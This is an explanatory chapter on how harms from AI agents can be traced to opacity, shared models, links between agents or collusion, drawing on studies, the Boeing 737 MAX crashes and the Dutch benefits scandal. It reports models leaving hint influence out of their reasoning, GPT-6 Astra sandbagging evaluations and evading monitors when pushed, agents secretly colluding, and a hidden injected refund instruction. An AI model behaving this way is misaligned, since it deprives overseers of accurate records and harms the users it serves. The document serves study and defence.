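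*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, gives the example of HubSpot, which sells customer management software. Businesses fill in HubSpot's templates to build their own agents, which run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of these agents, and the businesses cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Each form of opacity needs a different remedy:

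| Form of opacity | What would help |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Disclosure by whoever has the information |
| Lack of expertise | An expert who can explain the system |
| Nature of the method | A simpler program or better methods of explanation |
| Split knowledge | Someone who can combine what each firm knows and test the parts together |

Disclosure alone can help only when someone knows about a risk and is withholding that information. If a risk arises from the interaction of two components and nobody has tested them together, neither supplier has anything to disclose about it.

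### Whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a way around the opacity of their method. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They can test faithfulness by planting a hint that changes a model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

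In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. The model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not have clearly higher rates than smaller ones.

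How often models acknowledged an influential hint varied widely with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second scoring method raised the overall figure to 82.6%, and the figure for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. That method accepted any reasoning that contained a matching phrase, such as a mention of the professor's belief, while the main method counted reasoning only if it relied on the hint. A model that mentions the professor in passing but gives other reasons for its answer would meet only the looser standard.

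Results vary between experiments even for the same model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints 39% of the time, whereas Young found 74.8%. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, his broader criteria and later updates to the model may explain the difference. These percentages are not general measures of how trustworthy a model's reasoning is.

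People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who can also read the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the answers.

### Information that arrives from other systems

Agents get much of their information from emails, databases and other programs. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether getting information this way affects what models record in their reasoning. They gave 15 openly available models questions people disagree about, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with evidence of the user's own views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result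 of a tool, such as an email search, and was worded identically in both places.

For answers that followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the preference came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they received a plain summary.

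Gema and colleagues measure how often a model follows a preference without recording that it decided to do so:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no record of the decision. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between the two routes.

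The test shows that each answer matched the preference and that the reasoning did not mention tailoring, but not that the preference caused the answer. The researchers also wrote the tool requests themselves, so the models did not choose to look up the information. Still, the models' reasoning was least complete for information from outside the conversation, and an investigator most needs a record of that influence when deciding whether a harm came from one system's own decision or from its links to others. Rerunning the system without the outside input is safer because it does not rely on the model's account of itself.

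### GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read models' reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI found that this safeguard had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

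These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

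Outsiders cannot easily check claims that a model can be monitored by reading its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that such monitoring works only under five conditions: the model has to write out its reasoning to solve complex problems, people can read that reasoning, it is faithful, the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning reveals more than watching the model's actions. They propose one indicator for each condition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five indicators, but no single company has reported all of them.

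Opacity becomes hidden operation when a model leaves a plan out of otherwise readable reasoning. Readers who can't follow the reasoning know they are missing something, but a plausible, incomplete account may lead them to think there is nothing more to find.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official investigations into two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX describe the effects of hidden operation in unusual detail. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which made the nose rise more readily at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

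Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The early version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and if that sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS could move the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) cites a 2013 Boeing document warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury later acquitted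 him.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 report, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the sensor's faulty calibration, and the absence of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training.

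In early November, Boeing and the FAA warned pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements, and told them to use switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing described MCAS by name to airlines a few days later. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. The pilots used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS contributed but argued that the crew's handling of the aircraft did too.

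The crashes resembled a short cascade, in which a false reading passed from a sensor to the flight computer and then to the stabiliser. They were not examples of autonomy risk, since MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not choose how to reach a goal. The software worked as Boeing had designed it, but Boeing left it out of the manual, which made the cascade harder for the pilots to stop.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

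From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. The program sent the applications with the highest scores to officials for checking. Its use was hidden from parents, who did not know that a program had scored them. It was also opaque to the officials, who knew about the scoring but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no explanation of why a score was high.

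In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the program had used applicants' nationality as one of its risk indicators. It found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

The program was one part of a wider scandal. Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. The authority's treatment harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of whom went deeply into debt. A parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed the legislature and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

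### What the makers of agents disclose

People who deal with AI agents today may not realize they are doing so, just as parents in the Netherlands did not know that a program was involved in their cases. For 21 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Six agents identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does and connect from home or local IP addresses. Only seven publish stable identifiers and address ranges that a website can check, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

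If a hundred orders overload a shop's website, they may look to the owner like orders from a hundred unrelated customers. They could come from one firm's AI agents acting together, from unconnected agents that run on the same model, or from real people. The timing of the orders may offer clues, but the owner cannot identify the source from the orders' identifiers alone.

What agents do can also be hidden from the people who run them. Twelve of the 30 agents offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach a usage limit. A firm using one of these twelve may learn what the agent has done only from the effects of its actions.

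The makers disclose even less about safety. The AI Agent Index covers 45 pieces of information about each agent, and its researchers found nothing for 17% of all 1,350 entries and 56% of the entries on safety (135 of 240). They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. The index's *Further Details* page adds that only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents have a disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does.

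The figures describe public documents as of 31 December 2025, and the researchers did not test the agents. A missing entry may mean that a company ran a test and kept the results private, or that it never ran one. Disclosure would help a customer only if the results exist.

### Sources of harm or conditions for it

Opacity and hidden operation can be sources of harm even though neither does anything by itself, because most accidents need several factors, few of which are dangerous alone. Pilots who knew nothing about MCAS landed safely on the many flights where the sensor worked. The faulty sensor was not enough to cause harm by itself either, since it could not have triggered MCAS on an earlier 737 that did not have it.

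A more useful question is whether a factor started the harmful events or only allowed them to continue. On Flight 610, the sensor and MCAS would have begun pushing the nose down whatever the pilots knew. The pilots' lack of knowledge affected only their chance of stopping it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was similar. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its monitoring of the models' reasoning would probably have caught the agents' activity if it had been running. The lack of monitoring let the attack continue, but it does not explain why the agents started it.

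On this view, opacity and hidden operation are usually conditions that keep people from preventing harm, but they can also start it when people act on a false belief. Suppose a hospital stops keeping paper records because it believes it has two independent databases, but both run on the same server. When the server fails, the hospital cannot treat patients safely. The shared server caused both databases to fail, but the hospital gave up its paper records because it did not know the databases shared a server.

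In other cases, keeping people uninformed is itself part of the harm. A parent who never learns that a program used her nationality against her loses the chance to object, even if an official later approves her benefit.

Distinguishing between starting a harm and failing to stop it does not excuse people who conceal dangers, because responsibility and origin are separate questions. A landlord who hides a gas leak from his tenants may deserve most of the blame for an explosion, even though the gas came from a cracked pipe. Similarly, Boeing deliberately omitted MCAS from the manual, and a court can hold a company liable for failing to warn.

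### The disclosure test

An investigator can examine the role of missing knowledge with a counterfactual test: would the harm have been avoided if only the knowledge had changed? The test has four steps:

1. Name the person who lacked knowledge and the fact that person lacked.
2. Check whether anyone had the fact at the time and could have passed it on.
3. Imagine that the person received it, but leave the system, the rules and the person's powers unchanged.
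4. Judge whether the person could have prevented the harm in time, and probably would have.

Whether disclosing a function would have prevented a crash is often a matter of probability. Suppose 30% of crews would survive a certain fault without knowing about the function behind it, and 80% would survive if they knew. Out of 100 crews, 70 would crash without the knowledge and 20 with it. If knowing never makes a crew do worse, disclosure would have saved 50 of the 70, or about 71%.

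No such rates exist for MCAS, but three flights give some evidence. The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They had never heard of MCAS, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 had not heard of MCAS either, and they crashed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew flew after the warnings and still crashed. Knowing about MCAS was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for survival, although it would probably have improved the Flight 610 crew's chances.

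A fuller report from the earlier crew might have helped that crew more. The earlier crew reported some of the warnings but did not record that a stall warning had continued throughout the flight or that they had used the cut-off switches. With this information, engineers might have grounded the aircraft, or the next crew might have copied what worked.

Disclosure to the FAA before it approved the aircraft could have prevented both crashes, because the FAA could have required a second sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete and integrated function. But disclosure does not guarantee that a regulator will act. In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's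 lifetime, yet the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

In the Dutch case, the test's result depends on the harm. Tax authority officials knew the program used nationality, so they could have disclosed it. If the Data Protection Authority had learned of this earlier, it could have intervened sooner, and fewer parents would have faced extra scrutiny because they were foreign nationals. Telling the parents would have helped less, since a parent who knew her score would still have needed a court or regulator to change the program.

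Disclosing how the program worked would have done little about the repayment demands, and a change in the rules would have helped the affected parents far more. A parent who fully understood the program would still have owed a whole year's benefit if she could not document all her costs, and the highest administrative court upheld that strict reading of the law until October 2019. Some families came under suspicion for reasons other than a score. In 2014, the tax authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud.

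The test also gives a negative result when nobody knows the relevant fact. Before the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike could not have warned its customers about a mismatch that its own tests had missed. Some harms continue even after everyone knows about them. If two shops' pricing programs keep the price of milk high, a customer who learns how they do it still pays the same price unless another shop sells it for less.

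## Tests that separate the sources before harm occurs

Before putting a group of agents into use, the operator can run them many times with and without a suspected cause of harm and compare how often harm occurs. Unlike the disclosure test, which changes only what one person knew, this test changes the system.

### An experiment with links and shared models

Suppose an investment firm wants to know why its ten trading agents sometimes lose a lot of money. It runs them in a simulated market and counts a large loss whenever the ten together lose more than $1 million in a day. In the linked runs, the agents trade in one market and see one another's orders. In the unlinked runs, each agent trades in its own copy of the market, so its orders cannot affect the others. The firm also varies whether all ten agents use the same language model or different ones. The figures below are an illustration,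 not real results:

| Share of runs with a large loss | Different models | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 2% | 5% |
| Linked | 6% | 20% |

With neither links nor a shared model, 2% of runs end in a large loss, so the firm attributes 2 percentage points to single systems. Links alone raise the rate to 6%, which adds 4 points. A shared model alone raises it to 5%, which adds 3. If these effects added up, the rate with both would be 2 + 4 + 3 = 9%. The actual rate is 20%, so another 11 points appear only when the agents are linked and also share a model.

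Those 11 points depend on both causes. A shared flaw might make several agents sell at the same moment, and the links might then let the falling price trigger more selling. Cutting the links would lower the rate from 20% to 5%, a reduction of 15 points, and using different models would lower it to 6%, a reduction of 14. These reductions add up to 29 points, but making both changes would remove only 18 because the sum counts the 11 joint points twice. Any division of those points between the two causes would be arbitrary, but prevention doesn't require one, since either change removes all 11.

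The size of the joint effect depends on how one expects the causes to combine. Adding their effects is the better rule here because the firm wants to know whether the two causes act separately. If they did, the rate with both would be about 9%. Links triple the rate and a shared model multiplies it by 2.5, so multiplying the effects would instead give an expected rate of 15% and leave only 5 points of the observed rate unexplained.

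The firm also needs many runs. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on the 11-point figure is about 10 points either way, so the true figure could be close to zero. With 1,000 runs in each, the margin is about 3 points.

The same-model runs should use each of the firm's models in turn, because if they all used the weakest one, the firm could mistake the effect of a bad model for the effect of sharing a model. Models with different names may also share flaws, and sudden bad news can hurt every agent at once. The 2 points may therefore include losses that did not come from one agent's decision.

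### Adding private messages

In these four conditions, the agents could not send each other messages. To look for collective action, the firm can add the same four conditions with private messages allowed, making eight in total. Suppose allowing messages raises the rate for linked agents with the same model from 20% to 26%. The extra 6 points depend on the messages, but the agents may not have agreed on anything. One agent might have passed on a false rumour that the others believed, which would be a cascade.

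The firm should therefore read the messages for proposals, promises and divided tasks. It can also repeat the runs with a filter that deletes proposals but keeps factual statements. If the extra losses remain, a spreading error is the more likely explanation.

Reading agents' messages may not be enough. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called Colosseum, in which agents are supposed to cooperate on tasks such as allocating hospital resources, but some may secretly favour one another. A language model acting as judge could not reliably detect this alone, so the researchers also had to measure regret, meaning how far the outcome fell short of the best one available.

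The third factor can miss tacit coordination entirely, because blocking messages does not stop agents that coordinate without them. Trading agents could coordinate through their orders, much as the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment did through their prices. The resulting losses would then appear among the 4 points for links or the 11 joint points, and the firm would mistake collective action for interconnection.

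Hiding the orders would stop both this coordination and many cascades, so it could not distinguish them. Giving each agent new partners is a better test for programs that have learned to coordinate with a particular rival. It may not work for copies of one language model, which might coordinate with an unfamiliar copy immediately because both reason in the same way.

### Why observation is not enough

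A firm whose agents are already trading may still need the experiment, because its records may not show why the agents lose money on the same days. They may be responding to one another, or they may share a flaw or a source of news. The economist Charles Manski called this difficulty the "reflection problem" in 1993. A person and their mirror image move together, and someone who did not understand mirrors could not tell from the movements alone which one was causing the other to move.

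Consider two agents whose daily profits vary around a normal level. In the first case, they ignore each other but read the same news. The news shifts both agents' profits by the same amount, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of $4,000, and each agent's own mistakes shift its profit with a standard deviation of $2,000. In the second case, they have no news in common. Each agent's own mistakes have a standard deviation of $3,000, and each agent also adds half of the other's deviation to its own:

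x = a + 0.5y and y = b + 0.5x

Here x and y are the two agents' deviations from normal profit, and a and b are their own mistakes. Solving the equations gives x = (a + 0.5b) ÷ 0.75, and the same for y with a and b exchanged. In thousands of dollars, the results are:

| | Shared news | Response to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each agent's profit | 4² + 2² = 20 | 1.25 × 3² ÷ 0.75² = 20 |
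| Covariance of the two profits | 4² = 16 | 3² ÷ 0.75² = 16 |
| Correlation | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 |
| Correlation after the firm separates the agents | 0.8 | 0 |

If the news and the mistakes are normally distributed, the two cases produce exactly the same pattern of profits. The firm could not tell them apart with any number of daily records, but it could do so quickly by separating the agents.

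Precise timestamps sometimes help determine whether one agent responded to another, since a response has to come after whatever prompted it. But an agent that reads the shared news a second later than another will also trade a second later, without having responded to the other agent.

Nagaraj and Lee apply Manski's problem to groups of AI agents. They point out that a hidden common factor, a cascade and mutual response can all look the same in a group's total losses. More of the same data does not help, so the operator needs to change who can contact whom, or how strongly the agents respond, for reasons unrelated to market conditions. For example, a firm could toss a coin each morning to decide whether its agents may see one another's orders that day. Over many days, the news would be similar on both kinds of day, so the news could not explain a lasting difference in losses.

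An experiment that includes only calm days would underestimate the effect of the links if agents respond to each other more strongly under stress, as Nagaraj and Lee suspect.

### Comparing bottom-up and top-down estimates

An operator who cannot experiment freely can estimate the risk in two ways and compare the answers, much as financial supervisors do in stress tests. A bottom-up estimate starts with what each agent could do and what its controls could stop or reverse. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the difference for each kind of harm:

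mismatch = exposure weight × possible harm − control weight × harm the controls can handle

Suppose an agent could cause $1 million of harm and its controls could handle $1.5 million. In calm conditions, the exposure weight might be 0.3 and the control weight 1, which gives a mismatch of 0.3 × $1 million − 1 × $1.5 million = −$1.2 million, so the controls are more than adequate. Under stress, the agent might use powers it normally doesn't use, while its human reviewers fall behind. With weights of 2.2 and 0.4, the mismatch becomes $1.6 million, even though nobody has changed the agent or its controls. The formula applies only to reversible harm.

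A top-down estimate predicts the group's risk without examining individual agents. It uses a few observable factors, such as how common attacks are, how many agents share a model, how many steps agents take between human checks, and how long ago someone last validated the model.

Suppose a company has four groups of agents, and its top-down estimate uses only the number of steps between human checks:

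| Group | Steps between checks | Bottom-up estimate | Top-down estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $6,000 | $10,000 | −$4,000 |
| B | 10 | $14,000 | $10,000 | +$4,000 |
| C | 50 | $26,000 | $30,000 | −$4,000 |
| D | 50 | $34,000 | $30,000 | +$4,000 |

The best top-down estimate for each number of steps is the average of the bottom-up estimates for the two groups with that number. With estimates in thousands of dollars, the variance of the bottom-up estimates is 116. The number of steps explains 100 of that, leaving 16 (14%) unexplained. The gaps suggest that B and D share something that A and C lack. If the company finds that only the agents in B and D can exchange messages with a supplier's agents, adding that fact to the top-down estimate closes every gap.

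Nagaraj and Lee prove that the best top-down estimate always matches the bottom-up one only if the observable factors contain everything that determines the bottom-up risk. In their simulation, the factors explained 95% of the variance. The unexplained variance, 0.09, was all random noise. Adding a channel that the factors did not capture raised the unexplained variance to 1.53 and lowered the explained share to 53%.

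Unexplained variance therefore signals an unseen channel if it is larger than ordinary noise would produce. It does not identify the channel, which could be a link or a shared flaw. Agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than Nagaraj and Lee suggest, because the estimates can agree and both be too low if the company's list of connections and its observable factors omit the same channel.

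Nagaraj and Lee propose testing whether contact between agents matters by comparing many groups, or one group before and after a change in who can contact whom. The operator then checks whether the number of contacts per agent improves predictions for new data, since adding any factor improves the fit to old data. Finding no improvement would prove little, because the operator may have measured contacts badly, or the groups with the most contacts may also be the ones that share a model.

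### STPA step by step

An experiment can test only the causes its designers have thought of. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding possible causes. It follows from her view of safety as a control problem, and it looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

Suppose a water company uses one agent to run the pump that fills a town's water tank. A second agent buys the electricity and can tell the pumping agent to wait when power is expensive.

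1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is the town running out of water. The hazard, a state that could lead to that loss, is a tank less than 20% full.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who can command whom and what information each controller receives. The company's staff set targets for both agents. The buying agent can send a request to wait to the pumping agent, which starts and stops the pump. A sensor reports the water level to the pumping agent but not to the buying agent.
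3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The analyst checks each command in four ways, as the table below does for the command to run the pump.
4. **Work out how each unsafe action could happen.** The analyst considers wrong decisions, missing information, conflicting commands and faulty equipment.

| Check | Unsafe example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The tank is nearly empty, but the agent does not start the pump |
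| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The agent starts the pump while a valve is shut, and the motor burns out |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent starts so late that the tank cannot refill before the morning |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent stops the pump before the tank holds enough water for the day |

The late start in the fourth step has several possible causes, none of which requires a broken part. The pumping agent may decide to wait because it underestimates how much water the town will use, which is an autonomy risk. The buying agent, which cannot see the water level, may keep asking the pumping agent to wait, in which case the harm comes from the link between them. There could also be a common-cause failure, in which the agents of several towns use the same price forecast and all wait for the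 same cheap hour, when the local power supply cannot run every pump at once.

The company can then add a constraint, such as a simple switch that starts the pump whenever the tank falls to 40%, whatever the agents have decided. If there is enough reserve power for every pump, this would protect the town against all three causes, even if the company doesn't know which is most likely. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so the company would still need an experiment or operating records to learn how often each cause occurs.

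*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published safety argument for an AI system and concludes that the method can find causes that less structured analysis may miss.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that the main drawback of STPA is the labour. If each of 10 agents can send one kind of command to the other nine, there are 90 commands and, at four checks each, 360 checks. With 100 agents, there are 39,600 checks. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts, but such a tool can introduce its own hazards. When *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to one, the hazards included a call to the language model that the tool never logged and guiding rules that changed between runs.

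If agents can make new connections while they run, the diagram from the second step may soon be out of date. The analyst can treat "open a new connection" as a command and check it like any other, but cannot list every system the agents might connect to.

### Writing scenarios

Analysts can also write scenarios, which are useful for systems that nobody has built yet. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how AI agents might run much of a future electricity grid. The paper uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of serious damage to society or to a whole system of people and technology, which is close to the financial meaning but not limited to finance.

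Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute in Berlin begin with the participants and draw two kinds of diagram. The first shows who interacts with whom and separates direct communication from coordination through the surroundings, as when traffic lights coordinate cars whose drivers never speak to each other. The second shows the order of events and marks where a later event feeds back into an earlier one. The researchers then describe step by step how harm could develop.

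Herding, a form of interconnection risk, can begin when a favourable forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity and the price rises slightly. Programs that follow trends then buy as well. Trade news reports the rise, which leads to more buying, until the price has little connection with the cost of producing power and may suddenly collapse.

In another case, one seller's program tests a higher price. A competitor's program detects the increase and raises its own price, because it can earn more on each sale without losing customers. The first program then keeps the higher price or raises it again. The sellers never communicate, but their customers pay roughly what a monopoly would charge.

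Darius and colleagues put both herding and coordination between sellers in the class "unstable weak emergence", because in each, feedback reinforces a change and nothing restrains it. The class therefore does not distinguish interconnection from collective action, but the written steps for each pattern can, because they imply a test. If herding is the cause, hiding the first price rise from the trend-following programs should stop the later buying. If the sellers are coordinating, forcing the second seller to keep its price low should make the first abandon its increase.

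The collusion scenario does not explain why the second seller would match the price increase when it could stay slightly cheaper and take the first seller's customers. The pricing experiments had conflicting results on this point.

A third scenario mixes programs that follow trends with others that bet against them or try to mislead them. Darius and colleagues expect this mixture to make prices more erratic and harder to predict. If they are right, giving agents different strategies could add risk, so the investment firm should test several mixtures before treating variety as safer. The scenarios draw on earlier studies for many of their steps, but they do not show how likely the whole sequence is.

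### What safety benchmarks cover

An operator might prefer to rely on benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can run on a new system. Li and colleagues examined 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine deal mainly with risks among several agents, such as collusion, leaks of private information and manipulation by a compromised agent.

Some of the nine make comparisons that help to separate the sources. SafeAgents compared single agents with centrally directed teams, and on one set of tasks about risky computer code, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against the single agent and 83.7% against the team. In MultiAgentFraudBench, groups of fraudulent agents on a simulated social platform succeeded about twice as often when they colluded. The SafeAgents result shows that a team can be less safe than one agent, but not how much of the difference comes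 from links and how much from a shared model. As Li and colleagues describe them, none of the nine varies links and shared models together.

All nine benchmarks run in isolated test environments and give agents a limited set of tools. Six measure safety without measuring whether the agents do their jobs, so a group that refused every task could score well. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests deployed systems for cascades between agents or for coordination that develops over a long period. Xie and colleagues, among others, have tested cascades separately, but also under artificial conditions.

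Good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and rule-breaking under pressure to meet targets. Agreement among the four rankings of the models was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), no more than chance would produce. With only four benchmarks, the comparison could have missed modest agreement. It included none of the nine multi-agent benchmarks, so it did not test whether a model that is safe by itself is also safe in a group.

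## Tracing a failure to its source afterwards

Failure attribution is the task of using a log of what agents did to find which action caused a particular failure. Most research on it concerns teams of language-model agents that share a goal and take turns acting.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. The investigator replaces one mistaken action with a correct one, leaves the earlier steps unchanged and lets the later steps follow from the correction. If the team would then succeed, the mistake was a "decisive error". Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. An agent's action at a given step is decisive if

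Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that action corrected) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Which step a failure is traced to depends on what counts as a correct action. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to estimate the earnings from collecting bottles, using information from Wikipedia. One agent failed over several steps to find the price of a bottle. A second agent, which was supposed to validate the work, then used an assumed price, and the final answer was wrong. Xia and colleagues treat the assumption as the decisive error. But if a better search would have found the price, correcting the search, which came earlier, would also have prevented the failure.

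Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. Of these, 126 came from teams that a program had assembled, each for a single question, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion, so the final labels are partly matters of judgment.

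The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors. It named the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once (53.5% correct on average) and the step most accurately when it read one step at a time (14.2%). Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act at many steps, so a guess can be right about the agent and wrong about the step. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell almost to zero.

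Later methods do much better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the wrong final answer and trace backwards which earlier information each step used. They also look for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful approach. A language model then picks the decisive error from up to four candidates. The table gives accuracy when the investigating model does not know the right answer to the team's question:

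| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| One step at a time (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Liao and colleagues (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Liao and colleagues' method found the right step in only about 45% of the 184 failures, though that was more than any of the ten methods they compared it with. These results are self-reported and depend on the model used. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4o, step accuracy fell to 24.6% and 40.5%. Newer models alone do not solve the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), three 2026 models read logs from Who&When and another benchmark one step at a time and found the right step in only 11–32% of cases.

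A common mistake is to blame the agent whose work first reveals the problem. Xia and colleagues found that their method and competing methods often wrongly identified agents that verify results or search the web as the source, because earlier mistakes first become visible in these agents' work. These agents were also often the true source, so an investigator cannot rule them out.

Some of the disagreement may have no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid explanations, since the team could have reached the right answer in several ways. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting a known error in a working run, which is how a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, was built. Even in that benchmark, according to *DeFA* (2026), some cases have more than one acceptable answer.

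### Replaying a run

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment, but Liao et al. and Xia et al. instead have a language model judge from the log whether a correction would have worked. In a replay, the investigator restarts the run at a chosen step, changes something and observes the result.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To test a step, Shah's program keeps everything before it, has the same model choose that action again, and lets the run continue. This is called resampling. Because the model may choose differently each time, the program repeats it many times and compares how often the run ends badly. The results might look like this (the figures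 are an illustration):

| Resampled step | Runs out of 100 that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60 |
| Deciding to refund | 60 |
| Issuing the refund | 100 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100 |

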